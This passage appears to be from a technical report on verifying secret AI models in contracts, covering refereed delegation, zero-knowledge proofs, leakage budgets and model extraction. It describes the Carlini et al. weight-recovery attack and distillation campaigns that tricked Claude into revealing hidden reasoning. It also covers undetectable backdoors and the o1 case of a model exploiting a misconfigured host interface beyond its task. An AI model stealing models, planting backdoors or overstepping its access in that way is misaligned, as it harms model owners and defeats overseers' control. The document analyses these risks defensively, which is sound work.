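*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. A client hires two companies to train or run the same network, and a referee with little computing power steps in if their results differ. For training, the companies save the state of the network at intervals and send hashes of the saved states. The referee finds the first interval on which the companies disagree. They repeat that interval with more frequent saves, and the search continues until it narrows the disagreement to a single training step. With 20 saved states in each round, the companies repeat less than 6% of the training.

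Next, the companies send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, such as each matrix product. These hashes must be consistent with the ones they sent earlier, so neither company can change its account during the dispute. The referee finds the first operation where the companies' inputs match but their outputs differ, and performs it. This takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the network. If the dispute is about one answer from a finished model, only the search through the operations is needed.

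The client gets the correct result as long as one company is honest. If both are dishonest, the referee exposes one of them and accepts the other's wrong result.

Honest companies also have to get bit-for-bit identical results, so Arun and colleagues, like EigenAI, wrote routines that always add numbers in the same order. Their routines also give matching results on different types of GPU, while an EigenAI committee needs the same type as the operator. The routines made a Llama model with about a billion parameters take around 60% longer to run.

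In Verde, the referee has the network's structure, starting weights and training data, so Verde can't keep a model secret from the referee. A seller could reveal less by giving the referee only a commitment and opening only the weights used in the disputed operation. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights in a model with 7 billion parameters, this would reveal about 0.24% of the weights. But a dishonest challenger can choose which table to see by deliberately making an error in the operation that uses it. In a model with 32 layers and seven large tables in each, 224 such disputes, one for each table, would reveal almost all the weights.

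Refereed delegation, which Anchuri and colleagues use in their two-server protocol, also requires the challenger to have its own copy of the model. It therefore suits public checkers and open models better than secret ones.

### Proving only the secret part

Many sellers don't have a whole secret model. They take an open one and adapt it, so that most of the weights are public and only the changes are worth hiding. So and colleagues divide such a model into public and secret parts, and treat each kind differently:

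1. The seller publishes the public parts and keeps the weights of the secret parts.
2. When a request arrives, the seller runs each secret part and proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly.
3. Someone runs the public parts, using the results of the secret parts as inputs, and posts the results with a challenge window.
4. Anyone can recompute a public part and object. The two sides then narrow the dispute to one instruction, which a contract on the blockchain carries out.

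The method for the public parts comes from *opML* (2024). Nobody has to challenge the secret parts, because the contract rejects a proof that fails.

So and colleagues tested the savings on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With one proof system, a proof of the whole network took 3 minutes 12 seconds, while a proof of the first 16% took 36 seconds. With another, the time fell from about 11 minutes to under 5 when the proof covered 46% of the network.

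How much computation a seller saves on a large model depends on the prover. So and colleagues assume that a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary run. Proving only a tenth of the work then brings the total to about 101 times an ordinary run. *zkComposer* (2026) reports a similar overhead for the zkGPT system, which took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the model had generated in 94.55 milliseconds. At Sable's overhead of about 50 times, proving a tenth of the work would bring the total to about 6 times an ordinary run.

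The time and memory a proof needs depend on the secret part's share of the computation, which can be much larger than its share of the weights. For example, one attention block in Stable Diffusion, an open image model, contains just 0.3% of the parameters but compares 4,096 positions in the image with one another. A proof of this block would take an estimated 394 hours and 180 TB of memory, according to So and colleagues. Newer provers are much faster, but a seller should still measure how much computation the secret part takes before promising to prove it.

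The public parts can be checked only if the values that enter and leave the secret part are public too. Suppose the secret part multiplies its input by a secret number. If the input is 3 and the result is 12, anyone can work out that the secret number is 4, even though the proof revealed nothing.

The same thing can happen with LoRA, a common way to adapt open models. LoRA adds a small correction to some of the model's tables, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. W is public, while A and B are secret. In a layer 4,096 wide, A and B together might contain 131,072 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W, so a proof of the correction alone would take little computation. But it would reveal one input x and one result BAx per token. After 4,096 tokens with sufficiently varied inputs, which a single long request might provide, anyone could work out the correction by solving linear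 equations, apart from small rounding errors.

So and colleagues put whole attention layers into the secret part, which makes these equations much harder to solve but the proof larger. They also estimate the cost of copying a model by paying for answers and training on them. Their formula multiplies the price of an answer by the number of answers needed, which they take to be proportional to the *public* share of the model. This would make a completely secret model free to copy. The number should be proportional to the secret share, because a copier already has the rest. A seller that hides a tenth of its model then leaves the copier a tenth of the work, and would have to charge ten times as much per answer to get the same protection as hiding the whole model.

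The challengers can also see the user's input, or at least the values computed from it. A wholesaler that wants to protect its customers' addresses shouldn't accept this arrangement without further safeguards.

Later work has continued in this direction. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites DSperse, which reduces the work needed for proofs by verifying only selected parts of a model, and *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to LoRA fine-tuning. Buyers may not be able to buy any of this yet, since none of the four vendors that *Beyond Training* examined offers proofs of inference as a product.

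If proving the whole run in zero knowledge is practical, the seller should do that instead, because then no intermediate values become public.

### Proofs that cannot be passed on

A zero-knowledge proof hides the model's weights but reveals the fact it proves, which may also be sensitive. Suppose the seller proves to the wholesaler's auditor that 3% of its model's plans result in a late delivery. If the auditor forwards the proof to a rival, the rival can show it to every customer as certified evidence.

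A designated-verifier proof convinces only the party the seller made it for. In a simple version, the seller proves the statement "my model is late in 3% of plans, or I know the auditor's secret key". The auditor knows that nobody else has the key, so it concludes that the 3% figure is true. Anyone else has to consider that the auditor might have made the proof itself, using the key, so the auditor can tell people about the 3% but can't prove it to them.

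*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes such proofs for checking an agent's past answers. A replay service runs the declared model again on the recorded input. The agent then proves to one auditor that the new text matches the old one in at least a certain share of character positions. The auditor doesn't see the prompt or either text. Generating a proof took 174 milliseconds for 1,024 characters and 750 milliseconds for 4,096, and checking either proof took the auditor 1.3 milliseconds.

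These proofs are fast because they cover only the comparison of two texts. Zhou acknowledges that they don't show that the declared model produced the second text. A dishonest agent that controls the replay could therefore submit the same text twice. The auditor has to trust the replay service, which needs access to the model. This works for an agent built on a model that others can call, but a seller with secret weights would have to share them with the service or run the replay itself.

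The comparison is also a weak test. One extra character near the start of a text shifts everything after it, so the match almost disappears. Zhou ran nine models with randomness switched off and found that two runs of the same model matched in 54% of positions on average, compared with 11% for two different models. The best threshold for telling same-model pairs from different-model pairs was only 14.6%. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 matched almost perfectly, but two runs of Kimi K2.5 matched in only 17% of positions on average. An honest agent built on Kimi would therefore often fail the test.

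A proof that nobody can pass on also has drawbacks. If the losing side appeals, the seller has to make a new proof for the next arbiter. If a dishonest arbiter claims that a proof failed, nobody else can check. A contract on a public blockchain can't keep a secret key, so it can't be the designated verifier. A person or company has to check the proof instead and sign the ruling that releases the money. Anyone who steals the arbiter's key can forge proofs that the arbiter will accept. These drawbacks are worth accepting only if the proved fact would do real damage if it reached the wrong people.

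### Showing the secret to a court alone

Some disputes need a person to examine the secret, for example to decide whether a scoring method treated someone fairly. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered one in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. She asked how the agency had reached this result, and it replied that the method was a trade secret.

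In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be understandable, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. If the agency believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

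The ruling applies European data protection law, which gives rights to individuals affected by automated decisions, so it does not entitle a wholesaler to inspect a route planner. But a contract can provide for a similar procedure, in which only an expert approved by both sides sees the secret.

The expert needs a way to check that the seller has handed over the right model. If the seller committed to the model's weights before the job, the expert can check the weights received against that commitment, run the model on the disputed order list and report whether it returns the same plan. As with any re-run, the contract has to fix the software, hardware and random numbers in advance.

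The expert learns the entire model and could misuse it, so the contract should exclude anyone who works for a competitor and require the expert to delete all copies. Alternatively, a language model inside trusted hardware could answer narrow questions about the code, although it makes mistakes.

A court can question witnesses, order a party to produce documents and consider facts that nobody thought to put into a specification. But it takes far longer than a program. The court in Vienna referred its questions to the Court of Justice in 2022 and waited until 2025 for the answers. The owner also gives up control over the outcome, because the court may rule that the other side is entitled to see part of the secret.

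### Choosing a procedure

A contract can name more than one procedure, with the one that reveals least to be used first. For a suspected model substitution, the seller might have two days to provide a full zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the labels. If the dispute is about something the proof doesn't cover, such as hidden instructions to copy a competitor's work, an expert would examine the files in confidence.

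The contract can then treat silence as an admission and take the bond when the deadline passes. An honest seller may have good reason to withhold its evidence if the rules require publication, but it has no reason to stay silent if the answer reveals nothing secret and the loser of the challenge pays for the proof. The contract should allow extra time for technical failures so that an honest seller doesn't lose its bond because its GPU broke down.

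| Procedure | What the arbiter learns | Cost | Delay | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication on a blockchain | the whole secret, as does everyone else | $19.73 to $49,660 for a 6.41 MB file with all claims disputed | 13 minutes to 57 hours | the blockchain and the contract's code |
| Narrowing to one step | the inputs and result of one operation, if the rest stays behind commitments | at least two runs of the computation, each about 60% slower for a small Llama model | one or more rounds of messages and some recomputation | at least one honest party that can run the computation |
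| Proof of the secret part | the public parts and all values that enter or leave the secret part | roughly in proportion to the secret share of the computation | proving time plus the challenge window | the proof system, and at least one person who checks the public parts |
| Designated-verifier proof of a text match | whether the texts match closely enough | under a second of computation, plus a new run of the model | seconds, once the replay is ready | the arbiter and the replay service |
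| Confidential disclosure to a court or expert | as much of the secret as it asks to see | fees for lawyers and experts | days for an expert, often years for a court | the court or expert, and everyone who handles the files |

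## Measuring what outputs and proofs reveal about the model

A seller could settle every dispute with a zero-knowledge proof, without showing anyone its files, and still lose the value of its model to a customer who saves the model's answers.

Cryptographers define zero knowledge with a simulator, a program that receives only the public statement and writes fake proofs. It can do this because it chooses the verifier's random challenges itself, which a real prover can't. In a perfect zero-knowledge proof, the fakes follow the same distribution as the real proofs, so the verifier learns nothing from a real one except that the statement is true. But for a process claim, the statement includes the order list and the plan, so the buyer learns whatever the plan reveals about the planner, with or without a proof. The statement usually reveals the model's architecture too, because the verifier needs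 the number and width of the layers to check the equations.

Encrypting the whole computation leaves the same gap. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a service for tasks such as reading chest X-rays, in which the customer sends encrypted data and the server computes on it without decrypting it. The customer never sees the server's private weights, but Wei, Chen and colleagues accept that anyone can copy a prediction service through ordinary queries. They aim only to avoid making copying easier.

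A proof can help someone copy a model. A copier who buys recorded answers from a reseller has to trust that they came from the advertised model, unless they come with a proof that anyone can check. A model seller worried about this can use designated-verifier proofs.

### Counting the bits

An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. Forty yes/no answers therefore reveal at most 40 bits, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. Rowstron limits the auditor to 40 questions per session and allows four possible answers to each, which carry up to 2 bits, so a session reveals at most 80 bits. He concludes that nobody could reconstruct a 256-bit key this way, which is true within one session, but a buyer who asks for one bit of the key per question could recover it in seven sessions. The limit therefore has to cover all sessions, including those of other buyers who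 might share their answers.

The same arithmetic works for text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so an answer of 1,000 tokens carries at most about 16,600 bits, or 2 KB. A million such answers carry at most about 2 GB. At one byte per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 32 GB, so a million answers couldn't encode an arbitrary set of weights of that size.

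These figures are upper bounds, and real answers usually carry much less information because the buyer could have guessed most of the words. A token to which the buyer gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits of new information. If an open model that the buyer already has gives each token a probability of one half, 1,000 tokens carry 1,000 bits. When the seller picks tokens at random, some of this information is about the random choices rather than the model.

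A copier doesn't need the weights, however, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, and only the behaviour has to match. Suppose a rival knows that the planner uses one of 1,000 possible rules to decide which customers get the late slots. Ten bits are enough to identify the rule, and a single plan carries up to 287, since sixty orders can go to four vans in about 2²⁸⁷ different ways. A ceiling on the bits revealed can protect a long random secret such as a key, but it can't rule out imitation.

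### Copying through an interface

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered weights from commercial models. They used the last layer, which turns h internal values into one score for each token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's Ada model had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but its h was only 1,024, so every list of scores was a mixture of the same 1,024 columns of weights.

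With three tokens and h = 1, the score lists might be (2, 4, 6) and (5, 10, 15). Both are multiples of (1, 2, 3), so the layer's only column must be some multiple of (1, 2, 3) too. With real models, the researchers collected more than h lists, counted how many were linearly independent to find h, and worked out the whole layer except for an unknown change of coordinates. The interface returned only the highest few scores, but it let customers raise any token's score, so the researchers could raise each token in turn until the interface returned its score.

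Recovering the layer cost less than $20 for Ada and for another model, Babbage. Carlini and colleagues estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. The method recovers only one layer, but it shows why scores need to be counted separately from tokens. A full list of 100,000 scores at 16 bits each can carry at most 1.6 million bits per token, compared with 16.6 bits for the token alone.

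The copying that providers have reported since then is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another without copying its weights. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but providers forbid competitors to distill theirs. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing so in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026).

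Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In the same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

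Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
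| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Several of these campaigns tried to obtain the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, which Anthropic doesn't show customers in full. Instead, its interface returns a reference that the system uses to look up the hidden text when the conversation continues. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, started new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another company sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few successful ones on a larger scale.

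A seller that keeps evidence for later disputes can make the same mistake. If it gives the buyer a reference to a hidden record, it has to make sure that only the agreed arbiter can use the reference to open the record. A salted hash avoids this risk because no system turns it back into the data.

Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with these companies and, as Semafor notes, has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. But US security agencies have made similar accusations. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and said they had used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges with American models, according to CyberScoop.

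China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The ministry said companies worldwide, including American ones, use distillation, and accused the United States of "anxiety and double standards". It had also rejected an earlier accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. The introduction to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation of that earlier statement, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

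Even if everyone accepted the counts, they would measure how many answers the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic says its research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

### What verification adds

Checking an agent gives outsiders more to observe than its answers.

**Response time.** If the planner sends easy order lists to a small model and hard ones to a large model, its response times fall into two groups. A rival can use these times to work out which lists the seller considers hard.

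**Proof size.** A proof system such as NanoZK produces separate pieces for each layer, so the number of pieces reveals the number of layers. In the secret-circuit proofs of Shen and colleagues, the number of steps reveals something about how the circuit is built.

**Tool logs.** Even if the contents of every call are blacked out, a log still shows how many calls the planner made. Suppose the planner asks a map service for one driving time per call. Sixty customers form 1,770 pairs, so 1,770 calls suggest that the planner compares every pair. If the log shows 420 calls, a rival might guess that the planner first divides the customers into four groups of 15, because each group has 105 pairs.

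*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system that tracks an agent's performance over time to detect a swapped model. If the record is public, a competitor can also use it to see when the seller updated its model and which jobs the new version does badly. Payment records raise a similar problem. Xu and colleagues' payment request includes the price and the payee, so a competitor who can read all the requests could follow the seller's prices and count its offers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding sellers without a central registry exposes more information about who takes part.

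**Rulings on challenges.** With each ruling, the challenger learns the answer to a question it chose. If it can contest the claim that the planner is late in at most 50% of plans, then 25%, and so on, halving the remaining range each time, seven rulings are enough to find the true rate to the nearest percentage point. IP probing depends on forcing the owner to publish the secret, but this method works even if every ruling reveals only who won. A seller that forfeits its bond instead of answering also hints at where its valuable secrets are.

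For one delivery plan, the ceilings might be as follows.

| What the buyer sees | Possible values | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | about 2²⁸⁷ | 287 bits |
| Response time in whole seconds, up to ten minutes | 600 | 9.2 bits |
| Number of map calls | 1,771 | 10.8 bits |
| Proof size, from a list of 11 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Ruling on one challenge | 2 | 1 bit |

Verification adds only about 25 of the 312 bits, but these may be the most useful to a rival. Much of the plan follows from the public order list, since any good planner would put neighbouring customers in the same van, whereas the number of map calls depends on the seller's own method.

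A seller can measure how much an extra channel helps an attacker by trying to copy its own model. Wei and colleagues did this for a design in which customers run a public part of the model themselves and the server keeps a small private part. They worried that the values passed between the two parts would make the private part easier to imitate, so they compared the accuracy of copies made with and without the public part. Having the public part gave no significant advantage in the attacks they tested. They assumed that customers follow the protocol, so their results don't cover a customer who sends made-up internal values to probe the private part.

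### Countermeasures and their price

**Query budgets** work only if the seller can tell which accounts belong to the same customer. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Anthropic, or fewer than 860 per account. Xiaomi's campaign averaged about 13 exchanges per account per day, so a limit low enough to stop it would also stop ordinary customers. Anthropic therefore tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. In a market where anyone may challenge a result, an identity check excludes challengers who want to stay anonymous.

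A budget also limits honest testing, because a buyer needs about 3,000 answers to rule out an error rate of one in a thousand. The seller could let one independent auditor run this test and publish the result, so buyers don't each have to run it.

Aggregating test results greatly reduces how much they reveal about the model, with a relatively small loss of accuracy. Separate pass or fail verdicts on 1,000 test cases carry up to 1,000 bits, while the total number of passes carries at most 10. However, the total doesn't show which kinds of cases failed. The seller also has to publish totals for separate batches, because if it updates a running total after every job, anyone can subtract consecutive totals to find each job's result.

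**Delayed publication** makes it harder to link a change in the record to a particular job or update. But if the seller publishes once a month and switches to a worse model on the second day, buyers may not notice for four weeks. Delay also keeps the seller's bond locked longer, because the challenge window for claims that depend on the record has to start at publication.

**Fixed sizes and times** add work and delay. Padding the proof for Shen and colleagues' 4-bit multiplier to the length of the 5-bit one would raise the time from 53 seconds to about seven minutes. Padding each derivation only to the next power of two would at most double its length. If the lengths range from 2¹⁰ to 2²⁰ steps, this leaves 11 possible sizes, as in the table. Rowstron suggests hiding response times by making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, though he didn't build this. At that rate, 40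 questions would take more than 13 hours, far longer than any of his audits.

Rounding a score can hide a breach of contract. If the contract requires 99% and the seller rounds to whole percentages, a model that scores 98.6% passes. The seller can instead prove in zero knowledge that the exact score is at least 99%. The proof reveals only one bit and keeps the threshold exact, but buyers can no longer tell which of two passing sellers is better.

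**Withholding detail** can also take away the buyer's evidence. If an interface returns no token scores, the attack by Carlini and colleagues needs more queries but still works as long as customers can raise the scores of tokens they choose. Buyers, however, can no longer use Pal and colleagues' hidden test tokens, which rely on comparing scores. Anthropic says Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model. A summary is also weaker evidence of how an agent reached its answer.

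### Drawing up a leakage budget

1. **Name each secret and what it is worth.** A 256-bit key, a rule for assigning late slots and the planner's overall skill need different limits. Ask what a rival would pay for each.
2. **List everything that leaves the system.** Include answers, proofs, response times, logs, receipts, scores and rulings, and note who sees each one. Remove anything that no buyer needs and no dispute would use.
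3. **Count the possible values.** Add up the logarithms for one job, then multiply by the number of jobs. At 312 bits per plan, 300 plans a year come to about 12 KB per customer. Combine the totals of customers who might share what they learn.
4. **Compare the total with the secrets.** If it is well below the length of a random key, the key is safe from reconstruction. For a short rule or a skill, the total gives no such assurance, so go on to a copying test.
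5. **Try to copy the model.** Train copies on 300, 3,000 and 30,000 past answers, with and without the verification data, and let the checker score their plans for new order lists. If the verification data improves the copies noticeably, pad it, aggregate it or show it only to the arbiter.
6. **Compare the cost of copying with its value.** Suppose a good copy needs 3,000 plans at $20 each. The answers cost $60,000, so a rival that values the model at $50,000 has no reason to buy them. If 1,000 plans are enough, copying costs $20,000 and is worth it. It is cheaper still for a wholesaler that needed the plans anyway.
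7. **Reserve part of the budget for audits and disputes.** Otherwise, a seller that has used up its budget on sales can cite leakage as a reason to refuse the next challenge.
8. **Decide what happens when the budget runs out.** A seller can replace a key and start counting again. It can't take back what customers have learned about its planner, so it has to stop selling to them, raise the price or accept that they may copy it. Retraining the planner resets the count only for whatever the new version does differently.

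## What a check of outputs cannot establish

Suppose the wholesaler checks every plan it buys for a year, and all 300 pass. It still doesn't know how the planner will treat an unusual order list next week, whether the driving times in the plans match the actual roads, or whether the seller's agent copied a competitor's customer data while producing them. Faster proofs and larger bonds don't help, because the plans don't contain this information. The wholesaler has to learn more about the implementation or restrict what the implementation can do, and both reduce the seller's secrecy.

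### Rare behaviour and planted backdoors

If a fault affects one order list in a million, 3,000 random tests have about a 0.3% chance of revealing it. This may be tolerable for an accidental fault, which will rarely turn up in daily work either. The reasoning does not hold when somebody chooses the input. A dishonest seller could build a planner that gives the best slot to any customer whose order weight ends in certain digits, and then sell those digits to customers.

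Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a backdoor in a machine learning model can be impossible to find in practice. In their example, a bank pays a firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any decision it wants by changing an application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

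Their first result holds for any classifier. An investigator who can query both the original and the backdoored version cannot find an input on which they differ with any realistic amount of computation. The backdoored version therefore does as well as the original on every test the bank can run. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which online banking already depends on.

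The second result is stronger but covers fewer models. An investigator who receives all the weights and the training data still can't tell a backdoored classifier from a clean one. The firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple training methods, assuming that two mathematical problems are hard to solve. One involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the other involves finding a hidden pattern in random data.

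Neither theorem is about agents that call tools, and the second doesn't cover the training of large language models. But according to Allen and colleagues, there is no generally effective way to detect backdoors even with access to the weights, so buyers of larger models still have no reliable test.

A buyer could instead demand a proof that the seller trained the model honestly, including how the seller chose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this suits a buyer who specifies the training algorithm and rents only the computers. But the seller of a secret planner also supplies the expertise, so the buyer has no agreed algorithm to check the training against. Training the delivered model a little further doesn't reliably help either, because the backdoors from the first result can survive it.

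The best protection against a backdoor is to check every output. However well the seller hid the trigger, the wholesaler's checker will reject any plan with a late van, so a triggered planner can only choose badly among the plans that pass. If it normally finds a route of 292 km, the trigger could make it return one of 310 km, or give a favoured customer the earliest slot every day. The specification limits the damage, so a buyer who worries about backdoors should write a tighter one. The bank can't protect itself this way, because no program can decide on the day of the application whether a borrower will repay.

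### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some tasks allow another defence, which is to remove a backdoor without detecting it first. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, and somebody has made sure that 47 + 85 is one of them. The user draws a random number, say 60, and asks for 47 + 60 and 85 − 60. The answers are 7 and 25. The user then asks for 7 + 25 and gets 32, which is correct. The program never had to add 47 and 85. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which makes an error very unlikely.

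This works because the answer to one addition follows from the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues' methods for checking machine learning models need a similar pattern in the true answers. They cover tasks whose true answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and a class called Fourier-heavy functions, which includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. The methods only need to query the model, so the seller can keep the weights secret. They make assumptions only about the true answers, so they don't rely on the seller being honest.

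The method guarantees that the cleaned model has good accuracy on average and that its answers are essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor, but any particular answer can still be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no such method works without some assumption about the data, and they call their results preliminary.

None of this helps the wholesaler, because nobody knows a simple rule for deriving the right plan for one order list from the plans for other, randomly chosen lists. A buyer whose task does follow a simple formula could also train its own model, so cleaning somebody else's is worthwhile only if it takes less data or computation than training a new one.

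### Valid proofs about false inputs

A zero-knowledge proof covers the numbers the prover committed to, and those numbers can be false. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) calls the missing guarantee source integrity. The paper describes a gateway through which a company's agents prove facts about private data to one another. In the main example, a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a $10 million limit without revealing the amount, $7.35 million. The proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to generate and 1.0 millisecond to check.

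An agent can't produce a valid proof if it commits to an order of $12.5 million, but it can if it commits to $7.35 million, even when the client's record says $12.5 million. Gopalakrishna measured the gateway's overhead but not how often agents commit to false values, so the size of this problem in practice is unknown.

The best remedy is to generate the proof next to the database that holds the record and have the database sign the commitment. If the agent has to generate the proof itself, the database can sign the value before handing it over. Gopalakrishna also links the proof to an attestation from trusted hardware, so that a verifier learns which program read the value and nobody can combine the proof with a different attestation. Tests of this link have so far used a mock attestation authority instead of real hardware.

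An attestation also doesn't show what data the program received. The protected part of the machine may have no network connection of its own, in which case all its traffic passes through software that the machine's owner controls. The program itself therefore has to open an encrypted connection to the database. It must recognise the database by a certificate that is part of the measured code, or the owner could connect the program to a fake database. Gopalakrishna specifies these requirements but has not tested them.

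Even a secure connection can deliver a false value if the source is wrong. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. A trusted computer can guarantee that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. A map service may also sign a driving time of fifteen minutes for a street that closed that morning. A plan that uses this time passes every check, even though the van will arrive late.

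No proof will prevent this, but the parties can decide in the contract who pays for it. If the wholesaler publishes the table of driving times, it bears the risk of errors in the table. If the seller promises that vans will actually arrive on time, the seller bears that risk and will charge for it. A dispute then depends on delivery records instead of the plan, so the parties also have to agree on whose records count.

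### Harm done in producing an output

An acceptable output can come from unacceptable conduct. OpenAI's 2024 system card for the language model o1 describes an example. In a security exercise, the model had to break into a program and find a secret string, but a fault in the test system kept the program from starting. The model found a misconfigured management interface on the host machine, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy print the string. A checker for this exercise compares the answer with the secret string, so it would accept the model's answer.

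The harm can also lie in how the developer made the model. In June 2025 a US judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The authors who sued hadn't claimed that Anthropic's model gave users copies of their books, so checking its answers wouldn't have revealed the harm. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

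The best way to limit harm during a job is to restrict what the agent can reach. The wholesaler can issue a password that gives access only to tomorrow's orders, and the contract can require the agent to run behind a filter that allows connections only to approved services. An attested wrapper like the one that holds a guardrail could enforce the filter.

Such rules reduce secrecy, because a list of approved services shows the wholesaler which tools the planner uses, and a log of calls can reveal how it works. The seller can hide some of this by committing to the log and proving in zero knowledge that every destination in it is on the approved list. Gopalakrishna considers set-membership statements like this one suitable for such proofs. But the proof covers only logged calls, so the filter has to block every connection that bypasses the log.

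An agent can also do harm through approved channels. It could email customers in the wholesaler's name and persuade them to accept later slots, and the resulting plan would pass the check. The contract can forbid this trick, but nobody will anticipate every trick. A general duty to pay for damage to others covers more cases, provided the victims can find out who caused the damage. This requires a record that links each action to a seller, even if only a court may open it.

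Restrictions during the job cannot prevent harm already done during training. A buyer can ask the seller to promise that it obtained its data lawfully and to cover any claims, but a small seller may be unable to pay. An independent inspector can instead check the purchase records and licences, but would then learn where the data came from, which is often also a trade secret.

### Choosing a seller before there is anything to check

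In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to describe what can happen when buyers have to choose before they can judge quality. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls, and the price falls with it.

The same can happen with delivery plans. Suppose a plan that passes the checker is worth $20 to the wholesaler and one that fails is worth nothing. A reliable seller's plans pass 95% of the time and cost $15 each to produce. An unreliable seller's plans pass 40% of the time and cost $2 each. On average, the first seller's plans are worth $19 and the second's $8. If half the sellers are reliable and nobody can tell which, the wholesaler will pay at most $13.50 a plan. Reliable sellers would lose money at that price, so they leave, and the wholesaler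 then pays at most $8.

Mittal (2026) argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that today's agent protocols create this situation. An A2A card has no field for how often the agent succeeds at the skills it lists. A bad seller need not be dishonest, because a language model can mistakenly describe itself as competent. Errors also compound when agents delegate. If work passes through a chain of three agents and each is right 85% of the time, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

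Mittal proposes a "trust layer" on top of the existing protocols, with three parts:

1. Each agent publishes a more detailed claim. It might state that the agent summarises indemnity clauses correctly 91% of the time on a named test, that accuracy falls for documents over 8,000 tokens, and that the claim expires in thirty days.
2. Buyers test the agent on tasks with known answers, or rely on a signed report from someone who has. The report should contain enough detail for others to repeat the test.
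3. Buyers record how the agent's work turned out. When the seller changes the model, the old evidence expires.

Let g be what an unreliable seller gains by passing itself off as reliable, and c the extra cost of keeping up the pretence through tests and repeated dealings. Honest advertising is the better strategy when c > g. Mittal illustrates this with a simulated market in which good agents are right 92% of the time and bad ones 55%. Without the trust layer, almost every seller stops investing in quality within a few rounds. With c at 1.5 times g, about 58% invest, and buyers get close to 92% reliability. The simulation contains no real agents and Mittal chose its parameters, so it does not test the theory.

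When a task has an exact checker, a buyer can get much of the same effect from the terms of payment.

| Terms | Reliable seller's average profit | Unreliable seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| $13.50 for every plan | −$1.50 | $11.50 |
| $18, but only if the plan passes | $2.10 | $5.20 |
| The same, and the seller forfeits $10 if the plan fails | $1.60 | −$0.80 |

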